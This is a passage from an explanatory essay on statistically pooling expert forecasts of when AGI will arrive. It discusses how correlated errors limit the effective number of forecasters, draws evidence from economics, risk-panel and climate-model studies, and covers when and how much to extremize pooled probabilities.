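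The chance that AGI arrives within five years is 10% if the true correlation $\rho$ is 0.3 and 18% if it is 0.9, so a rough guess at $\rho$ is again better than assuming it is zero.

The overconfidence grows with the number of forecasters. With a thousand forecasters and the same median and correlation, the naive 90% interval would be 9.6 to 10.4 years, which is implausibly precise for an AGI forecast. The corrected interval would be 3.6 to 28 years, only slightly narrower than with five forecasters.

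These calculations assume that each forecaster's typical error is 0.8. If it is larger, the corrected interval is still too narrow, and no adjustment to the effective number will fix it.

### Groups that share more than others

Some AGI forecasters share more evidence than others. If two groups share no evidence, their effective numbers add. The three chart users in the earlier pool of four, whose errors correlate at 0.8, count as 1.15 independent forecasters. The fourth, who works alone, brings the total to 2.15 if the pooler's weights account for the correlation. A plain average of the four counts as only 1.82, because it gives the chart too much weight.

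Suppose we take every possible group of a given size from a larger set of forecasters, compute each group's plain average, and then average the squared errors of those plain averages. Diebold and colleagues proved that the result depends only on the mean variance and the mean covariance, however uneven the individual correlations are. In the example of four, half of the six pairs correlate at 0.8 and half at zero, so the mean correlation is 0.4, and putting 0.4 into the formula gives the same 1.82. An analyst can therefore ignore the pattern of sharing when using a plain average, but not when looking for the best weights.

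Usually the groups overlap a little too. Let $w$ be the correlation within a group and $b$ the lower correlation between people in different groups. For $n$ forecasters in $m$ groups of equal size,

$$k = \frac{1}{b + (w-b)/m + (1-w)/n}.$$

The three terms are the error shared by everybody, the error shared within a group, and private error. Recruiting more people reduces private error, but only recruiting new groups reduces the group error, and nothing reduces the error shared by everybody. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) likewise describes correlation as a constant source of error that adding experts does not reduce.

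Twenty forecasters in four groups of five, with $w = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, are equivalent to 2.30 independent forecasters. Adding 80 more people to the same groups raises this to 2.34, while adding one person from outside those groups to the original 20 raises it to 2.42 with proper weighting.

The more accurate forecasters may also be the less independent ones. According to *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, but a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members share least with each other. Suppose laboratory staff have an error variance of 0.5 and outsiders have one of 1, but the staff's errors correlate at 0.8 and the outsiders' at 0.3. One staff member is then more accurate than one outsider, the averages of six forecasts from each group are equally accurate, and the average of ten outsiders is more accurate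 than that of ten staff (an error variance of 0.37 against 0.41). With ten forecasters, averaging removes most of the individual errors but not the shared ones, which are larger among the staff.

When forecasters differ in quality, the effective number also depends on which forecaster is used as the unit. If Ben's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, Carla's have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8, the two together are worth 1.25 independent forecasters like Ben or 5 like Carla. Both figures are correct, but "five effective forecasts" would mislead a reader who pictured five forecasters as accurate as Ben. In more complicated cases there may be no exact figure, and Jacobs gives only upper and lower bounds for some of them.

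### Why the limit is so low

The formula surprised people. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) aims to explain it intuitively using Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how widely the data scatter in each direction.

We can plot two forecasts as one point, with Ben's on the horizontal axis and Carla's on the vertical. If the true value were one unit higher, both forecasts would on average be one unit higher, and the point would move √2 units along the diagonal. Errors in the forecasts scatter the possible points in a cloud, which is round if the errors are independent and equally large. If the errors are equally large but positively correlated, the cloud stretches along the diagonal, so it is harder to tell a change in the true value from error.

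The unit here is the standard deviation of each forecaster's error. With $\rho = 0.6$, the cloud's standard deviation along the diagonal is √1.6 = 1.26, so the Mahalanobis distance between the two possible truths is 1.41/1.26 = 1.12. With independent errors it would be 1.41. Squaring these distances gives the effective number of forecasters, which is 1.25 with correlated errors and 2 with independent errors.

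The forecasts of $n$ people can be plotted as a single point in $n$ dimensions, with one axis per forecaster. If their errors have unit variance and the same positive correlation $\rho$ between every pair, a one-unit change in the true value moves the expected position of the point by $\sqrt{n}$ along the diagonal, the line on which all the forecasts are equal. The standard deviation of the errors in that direction is $\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$. Both quantities grow with each added forecaster, and their ratio levels off at $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. Disagreements between forecasters are perpendicular to the diagonal, so a pooler can't learn from them how large the errors are along it.

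Morrison and Schmittlein also found that the formula gives bizarre results as the covariance matrix approaches *singularity*, the point at which some combination of the forecasts would have no error at all. Raising the correlation between Ben's and Carla's errors from 0.8 to 0.99 raises their joint worth from 1.25 Bens to 13. At a correlation of 1, Carla's error is always exactly twice Ben's, so doubling his log forecast and subtracting hers cancels the error. If he says 10 years and she says 20, the formula gives AGI in 5 years, with certainty. That isn't credible, so a pooler who gets a high effective number from very high correlations should suspect an error in the matrix before trusting the number.

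### Counting with eigenvalues

Some researchers count sources differently, using the *eigenvalues* $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the error cloud along one of its $n$ perpendicular axes, after scaling every forecaster's errors to the same size. The count is

$$k_\lambda = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The eigenvalue-based effective number equals $n$ if the forecasts vary equally in every direction, and 1 if all the variation lies along one line. When every pair of forecasters has the same correlation $\rho$, it simplifies to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho^2)$. This formula has $\rho^2$ where Clemen and Winkler's has $\rho$, so it gives a larger number for positive correlations below 1. With $\rho = 0.6$, five forecasters count as 2.05 independent forecasts by eigenvalues but are worth only 1.47 by Clemen and Winkler's formula. With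 $\rho = 0.3$, the two figures approach 11.1 and 3.3 as the number of forecasters grows without limit.

The eigenvalue count measures how many different ways the forecasters can be wrong, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* calls the dimensionality of the correlation structure, while Clemen and Winkler's number measures how well the pool estimates the true value. Variation across the diagonal raises the eigenvalue count without improving the pool's estimate. The eigenvalue count also ignores the signs of correlations, so two forecasters whose errors offset each other get the same score as two whose errors coincide. The count is useful for describing the variety in a group, but using it as $k$ in $\sigma^2/k$ will usually give an interval that is too narrow.

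"Eigenvalue estimate" can mean more than one thing, too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge about 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges by Clemen and Winkler's formula. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The paper also gives an eigenvalue estimate of 2.16 and treats the match as support for the simpler formula. That estimate can't be the count defined above, which would be about 3.9 given the average and spread of the correlations. Dividing nine by the largest eigenvalue would give a result close to 2.16, but this method gives nearly the same result as Clemen and Winkler's formula whenever the correlations are fairly even.

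### Dependence measured in other fields

Researchers can measure $\rho$ directly when they know the outcomes. Diebold and colleagues used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists about growth and inflation every quarter since 1968 and had 38 participants on average. For each group size from 1 to 20, they drew 30,000 random groups per quarter, averaged each group's forecasts and recorded the error. The correlation that best reproduced how the error shrank as groups grew was 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At those values, 38 economists are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation. Going beyond five forecasters brought little benefit.

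Part of this correlation arises because recessions tend to surprise economists, whether or not they have read the same reports. The pandemic recession surprised them most. Unexpected events can upset AGI forecasts for decades, so the errors in those forecasts could correlate strongly even if no two forecasters had read the same document.

Engineers and risk analysts have the longest record of testing expert panels. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) examined 28 panels from studies at Delft University of Technology. Besides the questions of interest, each panel had answered questions whose true values were known. For each of these, Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value, then correlated these results between experts.

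One illustration of the method used a panel of eight experts on dispersion, from a joint study by European and US nuclear authorities, whose average correlation was about 0.55. All eight medians were too low on 8 of the 23 questions. If the experts had been independent but each too low just as often, all eight would be expected to be too low on less than one question. Five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents had an average correlation of 0.32.

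Those two correlations use only the direction of each error. If the errors are roughly normal, correlations of 0.55 and 0.32 in direction correspond to about 0.76 and 0.48 in the errors themselves. The eight experts would then count as about 1.3 independent experts, and the five managers as about 1.7 independent managers.

Kallen and Cooke could reject independence at the 5% level in about half the panels, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But most of the other panels seem to have had too few questions for the test to detect dependence. Their table shows rejections in 11 of the 12 tested panels with at least 15 known answers, and in only 1 of the 14 with fewer. They noticed this pattern and suggested that more sensitive measures might reveal more dependence.

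A Bayesian pool that used the measured correlations did badly. On a calibration score where higher is better, it got 0.0001 for the dispersion panel and 0.02 for the rent panel, while giving the experts' distributions equal weight got 0.15 and 0.12. The Bayesian pool was also much narrower than the equal-weight pool for both panels. Perhaps it relied too heavily on the widths of the experts' distributions, a problem that adjusting for dependence doesn't correct.

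A larger and more recent set of panels shows similar dependence between experts. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) covers 40 panels, with 698 experts and 10,189 forecasts of quantities whose true values are known. The position of the true value within each expert's distribution had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. At that correlation, a panel of 17, about the average size, would be worth 2.3 independent experts. The experts were much more alike in where they put their medians than in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value.

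Cooke's data also give a reason for caution about any formula based on variances. The experts' percentage errors were so fat-tailed that their running average kept rising as he added forecasts, because ever larger errors turned up. Measuring errors in log-years, as in the date example, reduces this problem considerably, because a forecast that is too long by a factor of a thousand no longer outweighs all the others. The remaining errors may still not be normally distributed.

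Climate scientists have the same problem with their models. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) compares 24 models' simulations of the 1979–1999 climate with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature. It maps each model's errors and measures how similar the maps are. The eigenvalue method gave an effective number of 7.5 models. A second method, based on the spread of the correlations between distant places, gave 9.

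Before calculating these figures, Pennell and Reichler removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models. That makes sense for finding which models resemble each other in other ways, but averaging the models leaves their average error in place. With that error included, the eigenvalue count was only 3 to 4. This corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.5, for which Clemen and Winkler's formula gives an effective number of roughly 2. The same 24 models can count as nine or as two, and the lower figure is the relevant one for judging a pooled forecast.

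Some of the models came from the same centre or shared code, and their errors were clearly alike. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six of them, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%, so most of the similarity was common to the whole field. If AGI forecasts are like this, treating Kokotajlo and Lifland as one source will help less than it seems, because they may share more important assumptions with everyone else.

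None of these numbers applies directly to AGI forecasts. Cooke's experts answered many questions about measurable quantities in their own fields, and could overestimate one and underestimate the next. An AGI forecaster gives one date for an unprecedented event, often after reading the other forecasters. The climate count comes from maps of present-day errors, and Pennell and Reichler acknowledge that a model's skill at simulating the present may be weak evidence of its skill with trends. Their count also ranged from about 3 to about 15, depending on the quantity. Even among the same economists, the correlations differed between growth and inflation.

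For AGI the correlation could be higher than in these fields, because forecasters use the same charts and their forecasts are exposed for a long time to events nobody can foresee. It could also be lower, because the forecasters come from very different backgrounds and disagree by decades. Correlations between 0.4 and 0.8 appeared repeatedly in the other fields, and at those values even an unlimited crowd is equivalent to only 1.25 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

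### What a survey of thousands can add

The latest round of the AI Impacts survey kept 1,580 respondents. If their errors correlate at 0.3, they are equivalent to 3.3 independent researchers, and ten of them chosen at random would be equivalent to 2.7. The forecasting platform Metaculus describes an analysis with a similar result. Doubling the number of forecasters improved the average Brier score, a measure of squared error, by an estimated 0.012, and a crowd of ten was not much less reliable than a crowd of thirty. These figures may overstate the benefit of a larger crowd, because easy questions may attract more forecasters.

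A big survey matters more if the correlation is tiny. At 0.01, the 1,580 respondents would count as 94 independent forecasts. Researchers who rarely read AGI forecasts might well have a lower correlation than people who discuss them every week, but a low correlation can also come from careless answers. Suppose the respondents have the same common error as the five forecasters in the date example, but their total errors have a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 0.8. The correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.15, and the limit on the effective number rises from 1.7 to 6.7. But each respondent is also only a quarter as informative, so the higher effective number doesn't improve accuracy, and pooling can't reduce the standard deviation of the error below 0.62 for either group.

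Thousands of answers show precisely what researchers believe, which is worth knowing even if they are all wrong in the same way. They also let an analyst compare groups, such as academics and laboratory staff, for which ten respondents would be too few. And they can reveal shared error caused by a question's wording, as the two versions of the AI Impacts question did. If 790 people receive each version and their answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of only 1.5 points. That is small enough to detect a fairly modest effect of the wording, although the survey can't show which version produces more accurate answers.

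## Overlapping information and whether to extremize

A pooler who worries only about double counting can ignore what forecasters know separately. The average is then too cautious, as it was for the five forecasts of 70% that rested on separate evidence. The usual remedy is to extremize the average, but the right amount depends on how much of the forecasters' information overlaps, because extremizing too much double counts the shared evidence.

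### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the problem with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it and give a probability that it is the two-headed coin. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3. When both say 2/3, the pooled probability should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips.

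When calibrated forecasters each see a separate flip, their average forecast is still miscalibrated because it is too cautious in both directions. After two heads, the average probability that the coin is two-headed is 67%, but the correct probability is 80%. After one head and one tail, the average is 33%, but the correct probability is zero because a two-headed coin can't land tails.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts that sometimes differ is too close to the base rate. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the theorem to forecasts of quantities, which would include dates. They also explained it by how much forecasts vary from question to question. Calibrated forecasters who know more move further from the base rate, so a pool that combined everyone's information would vary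 at least as much as the best-informed person's forecasts. Averages and medians tend to vary less.

A short calculation gives the size of the shortfall. Suppose $n$ calibrated forecasters give forecasts with variance $v$, and any two people's forecasts have correlation $r$ across many questions. Calibration implies that each forecast's covariance with the outcome is also $v$. The average has the same covariance with the outcome, but its variance is only $v[1+(n-1)r]/n$. For every point by which the average exceeds the base rate, the best linear prediction of the outcome therefore exceeds it by

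$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

points. With five forecasters and $r = 0.5$ this is 1.67, so an average 10 points above the base rate should be about 17 points above it. The expression looks like the effective number of sources, but $r$ is the correlation between the forecasts themselves and not between their errors.

### Two reasons for extremizing

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used a common formula for extremizing a pooled probability $p$:

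$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

This multiplies the log-odds by $a$. At $a = 1$ nothing changes, and larger values push the pool towards 0 or 1.

One reason to extremize is random error near the ends of the probability scale. If the evidence supports 99%, a forecaster can overestimate by less than one percentage point but underestimate by dozens, so the mean forecast tends to fall below 99%. The median avoids this bias if errors in each direction are equally likely, and averaging log-odds arguably avoids it too.

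Forecasters also moderate their forecasts to allow for evidence they don't have. Someone whose own evidence points strongly to "yes" may say 60% because other people could have evidence for "no". That is sensible for one person, but when everyone allows for evidence that someone else in the group has, the mean, median and average log-odds all stay too close to 50%. If each forecaster has multiplied their log-odds by $c$ to allow for missing information, the pooler can undo this with an extremizing factor of $a = 1/c$.

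Baron and colleagues estimated the best $a$ using 80 questions with two possible answers from the first year of a forecasting tournament on international events. For each question, they grouped forecasters by self-rated expertise. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Self-rated expertise | Pool | Best $a$ | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
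| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The medians needed less extremizing than the means, as expected if random error affects only the means. The experts' forecasts needed less than the others', presumably because the experts thought they were missing less information. Baron and colleagues chose each factor after they knew the outcomes, so a factor chosen in advance would probably have helped less. In later data, they found cases where the best $a$ was below 1, probably because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

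### The partial-information model

To work out how far to extremize, a pooler needs a model of what each forecaster knows. Satopää and colleagues treat all the information about an event as the sum of many tiny pieces, some positive (pointing to "yes") and some negative (pointing to "no"). The event happens if the sum is positive. The sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the prior probability is 50%.

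Forecaster $i$ sees a share $\delta_i$ of the pieces, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and knows their sum $x_i$. The rest has mean 0 and variance $1-\delta_i$. The forecaster's probability that the total is positive is therefore

$$p_i = \Phi\left(\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{1-\delta_i}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A pooler who knows $\delta_i$ can run this backwards to recover the sum, $x_i = \Phi^{-1}(p_i)\sqrt{1-\delta_i}$.

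The pooler also needs to know how much each pair of forecasters has seen in common. Let $\mathbf{K}$ be a table with the amounts $\delta_i$ on the diagonal and the amount that each pair shares elsewhere. Let $\mathbf{d}$ list the amounts $\delta_i$ and $\mathbf{x}$ the sums. The best pool is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{x}}{\sqrt{1-\mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{d}}}\right).$$

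The numerator is the best estimate of the total, and the denominator is the standard deviation of what remains uncertain.

In the symmetric case, all $n$ forecasters have the same amount of information $\delta$, and any two share a proportion $\lambda$ of it. The proportion $\lambda$ is the *information overlap*. The formula becomes

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_i x_i \,/\, [1+(n-1)\lambda]}{\sqrt{1 - n\delta\,/\,[1+(n-1)\lambda]}}\right).$$

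If five forecasters each give 70% and $\delta = 0.1$, each forecaster's sum is $\Phi^{-1}(0.7)$ × √0.9 = 0.524 × √0.9 = 0.497. At 50% overlap, the numerator is 5 × 0.497/3 = 0.829 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.5/3) = 0.913. The pooled forecast is Φ(0.829/0.913) = Φ(0.908), or 82%.

The table shows the pool at other values of overlap and $\delta$:

| Overlap λ | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
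| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 50% | 81% | 82% | 85% |
| 0 | 99.6% | 99.98% | Impossible |

The last cell is impossible because five people can't each have a separate 30% of the information. Overlap matters far more than $\delta$ in this example. A pooler who knows only that the overlap is about 90% can safely leave the forecasts almost unchanged. Most of the increase happens when the overlap is low, so assuming independence is again the worst guess.

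With no overlap and $\delta = 0.1$, the pool is even more extreme than the 98.6% that the product rule gives for five forecasts of 70%. The product rule treats each forecast as a separate noisy sign of the answer, whereas here the pieces of information add up to the answer, so five people with a tenth each have together seen half of it. The unseen half would have to fall 3.5 standard deviations below its mean to reverse the result.

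But five such forecasts would be very unusual. Someone who has seen a tenth of the information gives a probability of 70% or more on only about 6% of questions. Five such people with no information in common would all do so on about one in 1.5 million questions, whereas five who had seen the same tenth would do so on 6%. So when forecasters know little, matching bold forecasts suggest that their information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues use this kind of evidence to estimate both $\delta$ and $\lambda$ from the forecasts of a single event.

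Overlap is also different from error correlation. Suppose two forecasters have each seen a separate tenth of the information. They share no evidence, but the errors in their estimates of the total have a correlation of 0.89 because both have missed the same 80%. With that correlation, the formula for the effective number of sources would count five such forecasters as only 1.1 independent ones. The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the truth, but these forecasters systematically stay near the prior because they have seen so little, and a pooler can correct for that. So a high error correlation on past questions doesn't prove that forecasters relied on the same evidence.

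Forecasters rarely know equal amounts. Satopää and Ungar simulated five forecasters predicting a quantity, with the amount each knew, $\delta$, ranging from 0.12 to 0.20, and estimated the best factor for extremizing a weighted average of their forecasts. When their information didn't overlap, the factor was 5.0, and extremizing cut the mean squared error from 0.70 to 0.20. When every pair shared 0.12, which was everything the least-informed forecaster knew, the factor fell to 1.3, and extremizing cut the error only from 0.79 to 0.78.

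The best possible pool in the high-overlap case had an error of 0.68. It adds the four better-informed forecasts and subtracts the least-informed one three times. Those four forecasts contain the shared information four times, and the subtraction leaves one copy, much as dividing by the shared odds does in Dietrich's rule. Multiplying an average by a constant makes the pool more extreme but can't remove the extra copies, so evidence that several people share still counts for too much compared with evidence that only one person has.

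### Tests on real forecasts

Satopää and colleagues tested the symmetric partial-information formula on predictions about 123 events by 44 superforecasters from the same tournament series, with 17 to 34 of them forecasting each event. Averaging their probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.132, and averaging their log-odds gave 0.128. The formula scored 0.123 without using past outcomes to set its parameters.

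The improvement is small, and Satopää and colleagues present the test as a simple example, not a thorough evaluation. Only 23 of the 123 events happened, so always forecasting 19% would have scored 0.152. The model's prior is 50%, and most of the pooled forecasts were presumably below that, so extremizing would have moved them towards "no", which was usually the right answer. The test doesn't show how the formula would do on questions where forecasters lean the wrong way.

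Teams of superforecasters are an exception, because their average forecasts often need "very little or no extremizing". Satopää and colleagues explain that superforecasters know a great deal and work in groups, so both $\delta$ and the overlap are high. Each member's forecast already includes most of what the others know. In general, Satopää and colleagues expect a pool to need more extremizing when the forecasters are numerous, diverse and expert, and less when they collaborate, share resources or face a difficult problem.

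They also proved that, in their model, a small move away from 50% is more likely to improve an average than to worsen it, unless every forecaster has the same information. (The average they studied is the mean of $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$, which behaves much like the mean of the log-odds.) This supports extremizing a little by default, but it doesn't support any particular factor, and on any one question the best adjustment might be towards 50%.

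### A factor for unknown overlap

A pooler who can't estimate the overlap might look for a factor that does tolerably well whatever it is. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derived one for forecasts of numerical quantities. The pool is

$$\text{prior} + d \times (\text{average forecast} - \text{prior}),$$

and for $n$ experts the recommended factor is

$$d = \frac{n\left(\sqrt{3n^2-3n+1}-2\right)}{n^2-n-1}.$$

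This gives 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten. As $n$ grows, it approaches √3, or about 1.73.

Neyman and Roughgarden compare a pool's improvement over the prior with the improvement someone who knew all the experts' information would achieve. They ask what fraction of that improvement the pool achieves in the worst case. With five experts, averaging guarantees 34% and extremizing by a factor of 1.53 guarantees 41%. No rule that doesn't use the prior can guarantee more than 36%.

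The guarantee depends on an assumption called *projective substitutes*. Roughly, each additional expert's information adds less than the one before. More exactly, if everybody learns what one more expert knows, any group of experts gets better at predicting what any other group believes. The assumption fails if two experts each see a random bit and the question is whether the bits differ. Each says 50%, and although together they know the answer, pooling their forecasts can't recover it. AGI forecasters might occasionally be in a similar position. For example, one might know that a training method will work only on a new kind of chip, and another that the chip will soon be available. Neither fact alone would move their forecasts much.

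The extremizing factor is a compromise because it has to cover every permitted case. Neyman and Roughgarden compare experts who all have the same information with experts whose independent information adds up to the answer. The best factor is 1 in the first case and $n$ in the second. For five experts with the same information, averaging achieves all of the possible improvement and extremizing by 1.53 achieves 72%. For five with independent information, averaging achieves 36% and extremizing by 1.53 achieves 52%. Someone who is fairly sure that the experts share nearly all their information would be better off averaging, regardless of the worst-case guarantee.

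Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, tentatively recommended this factor as a default for pooling probabilities. His version multiplies the average log-odds by $d$. This goes beyond the theorem, because Neyman and Roughgarden worked with the forecasts themselves, not their log-odds. He tested it on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. The average log-odds had a Brier score of 0.116, and extremizing away from 50% improved it to 0.111. Extremizing away from 36%, the proportion of questions that had resolved "yes", improved it to 0.106. Sevilla knew that proportion only in hindsight, and he was more hesitant to recommend this version, which requires good evidence that the proportion stays fairly constant over time.

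Sevilla also noted that 1.73 was within the range an earlier analysis found for geopolitical questions. But that range ran from 1.16 to 3.92, and extremizing a pooled 70% by factors in that range would give anything from 73% to 97%.

### Extremizing an arrival distribution

The simplest way to extremize an arrival distribution is to multiply the log-odds for every year by the same factor. With a factor of 1.73, cumulative probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% become about 8%, 50% and 92%. The median stays the same and the distribution narrows around it. The new 80% interval covers a range of years to which the old distribution gave only a 56% chance. The tails shrink most in relative terms, with a 5% chance of very early arrival falling to 0.6%.

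If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped in log-years, this divides its standard deviation by about 1.73 and its variance by 3. Averaging three independent forecasts would reduce the variance by the same amount, so using this factor treats the pooled forecasts as being as informative as three independent ones. Under Winkler's model, with errors unrelated to the truth, that requires an error correlation of only 0.17 among five forecasters, or 0.33 in an unlimited crowd. Studies in other fields have often found correlations of 0.4 to 0.8, which imply factors of 1.1 to 1.4 for five forecasters and 1.1 to 1.6 for an unlimited crowd.

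In the earlier example, five forecasters all gave a median of 10 years. Averaging their identical curves gives a 19% chance of arrival within five years. The correct figure was 15%, which corresponds to an extremizing factor of about 1.2. Extremizing by 1.73 gives 8%, so in this case it would be better not to extremize at all than to use that factor.

Extremizing factors from yes-or-no tournaments may also be too large for a question about dates. If the five forecasters' errors were independent, the correct factor in this example would be about √5, or 2.2. The product rule, applied to each year as a separate yes-or-no question, would use 5. That rule assumes the forecasts are independent given whether AGI arrives by, say, 2040. But "by 2040" includes both 2028 and 2039, and all five forecasts would tend to be earlier if AGI arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2039. So even forecasts that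 are independent given the exact date are still related given only the yes-or-no answer.

### Which baseline to extremize from

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from what people would believe without the forecasters' information. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have found reasons to expect more rain than usual, so the pooler should raise the 30%. Moving it away from 50% would lower it instead.

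A baseline of 50% for AGI arriving by any given year is hard to defend. As a prior, it would mean a 50% chance that AGI arrives immediately and a 50% chance that it never does. The baseline should be a cumulative probability of arrival that rises over time.

The choice of baseline to extremize away from can matter more than the extremizing factor. Epoch AI's 2023 pool of judgement-based forecasts gave 57% by 2050. With a factor of 1.73, extremizing away from 50% raises this to 62%. Extremizing by the same factor away from the 11% given by Davidson's model raises it to 88%.

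Extremizing away from a realistic baseline also moves the median. Suppose the prior median is 30 years, the pooled median is 10, and the pooler extremizes the date itself on the log scale. A factor of 1.73 moves the median to 4.5 years, and even the factor of 1.3 from Satopää and Ungar's high-overlap simulation moves it to 7.2. A pooler who uses 50% as the baseline for every year leaves it at 10. Extremizing away from 50% implies that the forecasters are more certain together than separately, while extremizing away from the prior implies that they have each moved only part of the way from an old view to the right one.

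Using a separate baseline probability for each year can produce an impossible curve. Suppose the pooled probability that AGI has arrived rises from 60% to 62% while the baseline rises from 20% to 30%. Extremizing by 1.73 would make the probability fall from 85% to 81%. The pooler can avoid this by dividing the future into periods, adding "never" as the last option, extremizing the probability of each option, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

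The probability that AGI never arrives also needs care with the 50% baseline, because extremizing changes it too. If the pool gives "never" a 20% chance, extremizing every year by a factor of 1.73 cuts that to 8%. Someone pooling forecasts only to narrow the range of dates would also have made a strong claim about whether AGI is possible.

There is no record of past AGI arrivals from which to calculate a base rate. A pooler could instead use the crowd's earlier forecast as the baseline, or the forecast of calibrated generalists who haven't studied AI. If the baseline is an earlier forecast, extremizing exaggerates any change since then. That makes sense if each forecaster changed their mind because of different news. But many forecasters shortened their timelines after ChatGPT, and exaggerating that change would count ChatGPT more than once.

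### Whether to extremize AGI pools

The argument for extremizing is strongest when forecasters have little contact and different kinds of knowledge. A chip engineer, an economist and a machine-learning researcher who have never read one another's forecasts could each have evidence that the others lack, and an average would not make full use of it. People who avoid deferring to others, as Greenblatt says he usually does, also contribute more separate information to the pool. If forecasters are calibrated and their information does not overlap completely, Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem guarantees that a plain average of their probabilities is too cautious.

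The researcher survey gives another reason to extremize, one that doesn't depend on forecasters having separate evidence. Careless or confused answers pull the arithmetic mean of the probabilities towards 50%, so Grace's team may have published curves that were too flat. Adamczewski's median curves were more confident than the mean curves for every milestone he compared, as Baron and colleagues would expect. Someone who already uses the median has made part of the correction and would need a smaller extremizing factor.

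But the theorem requires calibrated forecasters, and nobody has shown that forecasters are calibrated about AGI. If their individual distributions are too narrow, averaging usefully widens them and extremizing narrows them again. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could reduce or reverse the need to extremize. A shared bias would also make extremizing harmful. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated recent progress. If such a group gave a 20% chance to something that then happened, extremizing away from 50% would have lowered its forecast to 8%.

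Much of the uncertainty about AGI is also uncertainty that pooling can't remove. Baron and colleagues distinguish information that a forecaster lacks but someone else has from uncertainty that nobody can yet reduce. Nobody knows whether the next few years will bring a breakthrough, a war over chip supplies or strict regulation, so a forecaster who gives a wide range of dates for these reasons should keep it even after hearing from a thousand others. By contrast, tournament questions usually resolve within months, and more of the relevant information already exists somewhere.

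The best-known AGI forecasters also share so much information that they resemble the superforecaster teams more than strangers. Satopää and colleagues advise averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together. A pool of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, for example, probably needs almost no extremizing.

If the forecasters also define AGI differently, extremizing their pool would sharpen a forecast of nothing in particular.

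An extremizing factor between 1 and about 1.4 seems easier to justify than 1.73 for a mixed pool of people who answer the same question, but only if their individual distributions aren't already too narrow. A factor of 1.2 changes probabilities of 20% and 80% to 16% and 84%. Changing the survey's wording can shift the answers more than that.

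## Estimating the overlap before AGI arrives

The right amount of extremizing, like the weights and width of a Bayesian pool, depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Nobody can estimate this overlap from the forecasts alone. In the common-error model, $x_i = \theta + c + e_i$, the true date $\theta$ and the common error $c$ always appear as a sum, and only the private error $e_i$ differs between forecasters. The same ten medians, all between 8 and 12 years, could arise if AGI is about 10 years away and the forecasters have no common error, or if it is 20 years away and they all trust a chart that halves the time.

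Asking more people doesn't help estimate the overlap. As the crowd grows, its average settles at $\theta + c$ and the variance of its answers settles at $\sigma_e^2$, the private part. This leaves the common variance $\sigma_c^2$ unknown, so $\rho$ can be anything from 0 to nearly 1. Asking the same people every month doesn't help much either, because all their answers are about one arrival date. Waiting helps a little, because if the common error makes the forecasts too early, people will notice when the dates pass without AGI, but if it makes them too late, nobody can be sure until AGI arrives.

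In *Analysis of Correlated Expert Judgments from Extended Pairwise Comparisons*, Merrick, Van Dorp and Singh learned about the dependence between experts from the experts' answers to many related questions about ferry risk. An AGI version might ask which of two setbacks, such as a chip shortage or a lack of training data, would delay AGI more. Forecasters who repeatedly depart from the usual answers in the same direction probably think alike. But this method wouldn't detect a mistake that every forecaster made, because the mistake would look like the right answer.

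To estimate the common part, a pooler therefore has to bring in something besides the forecast dates.

### Disagreement and stated uncertainty

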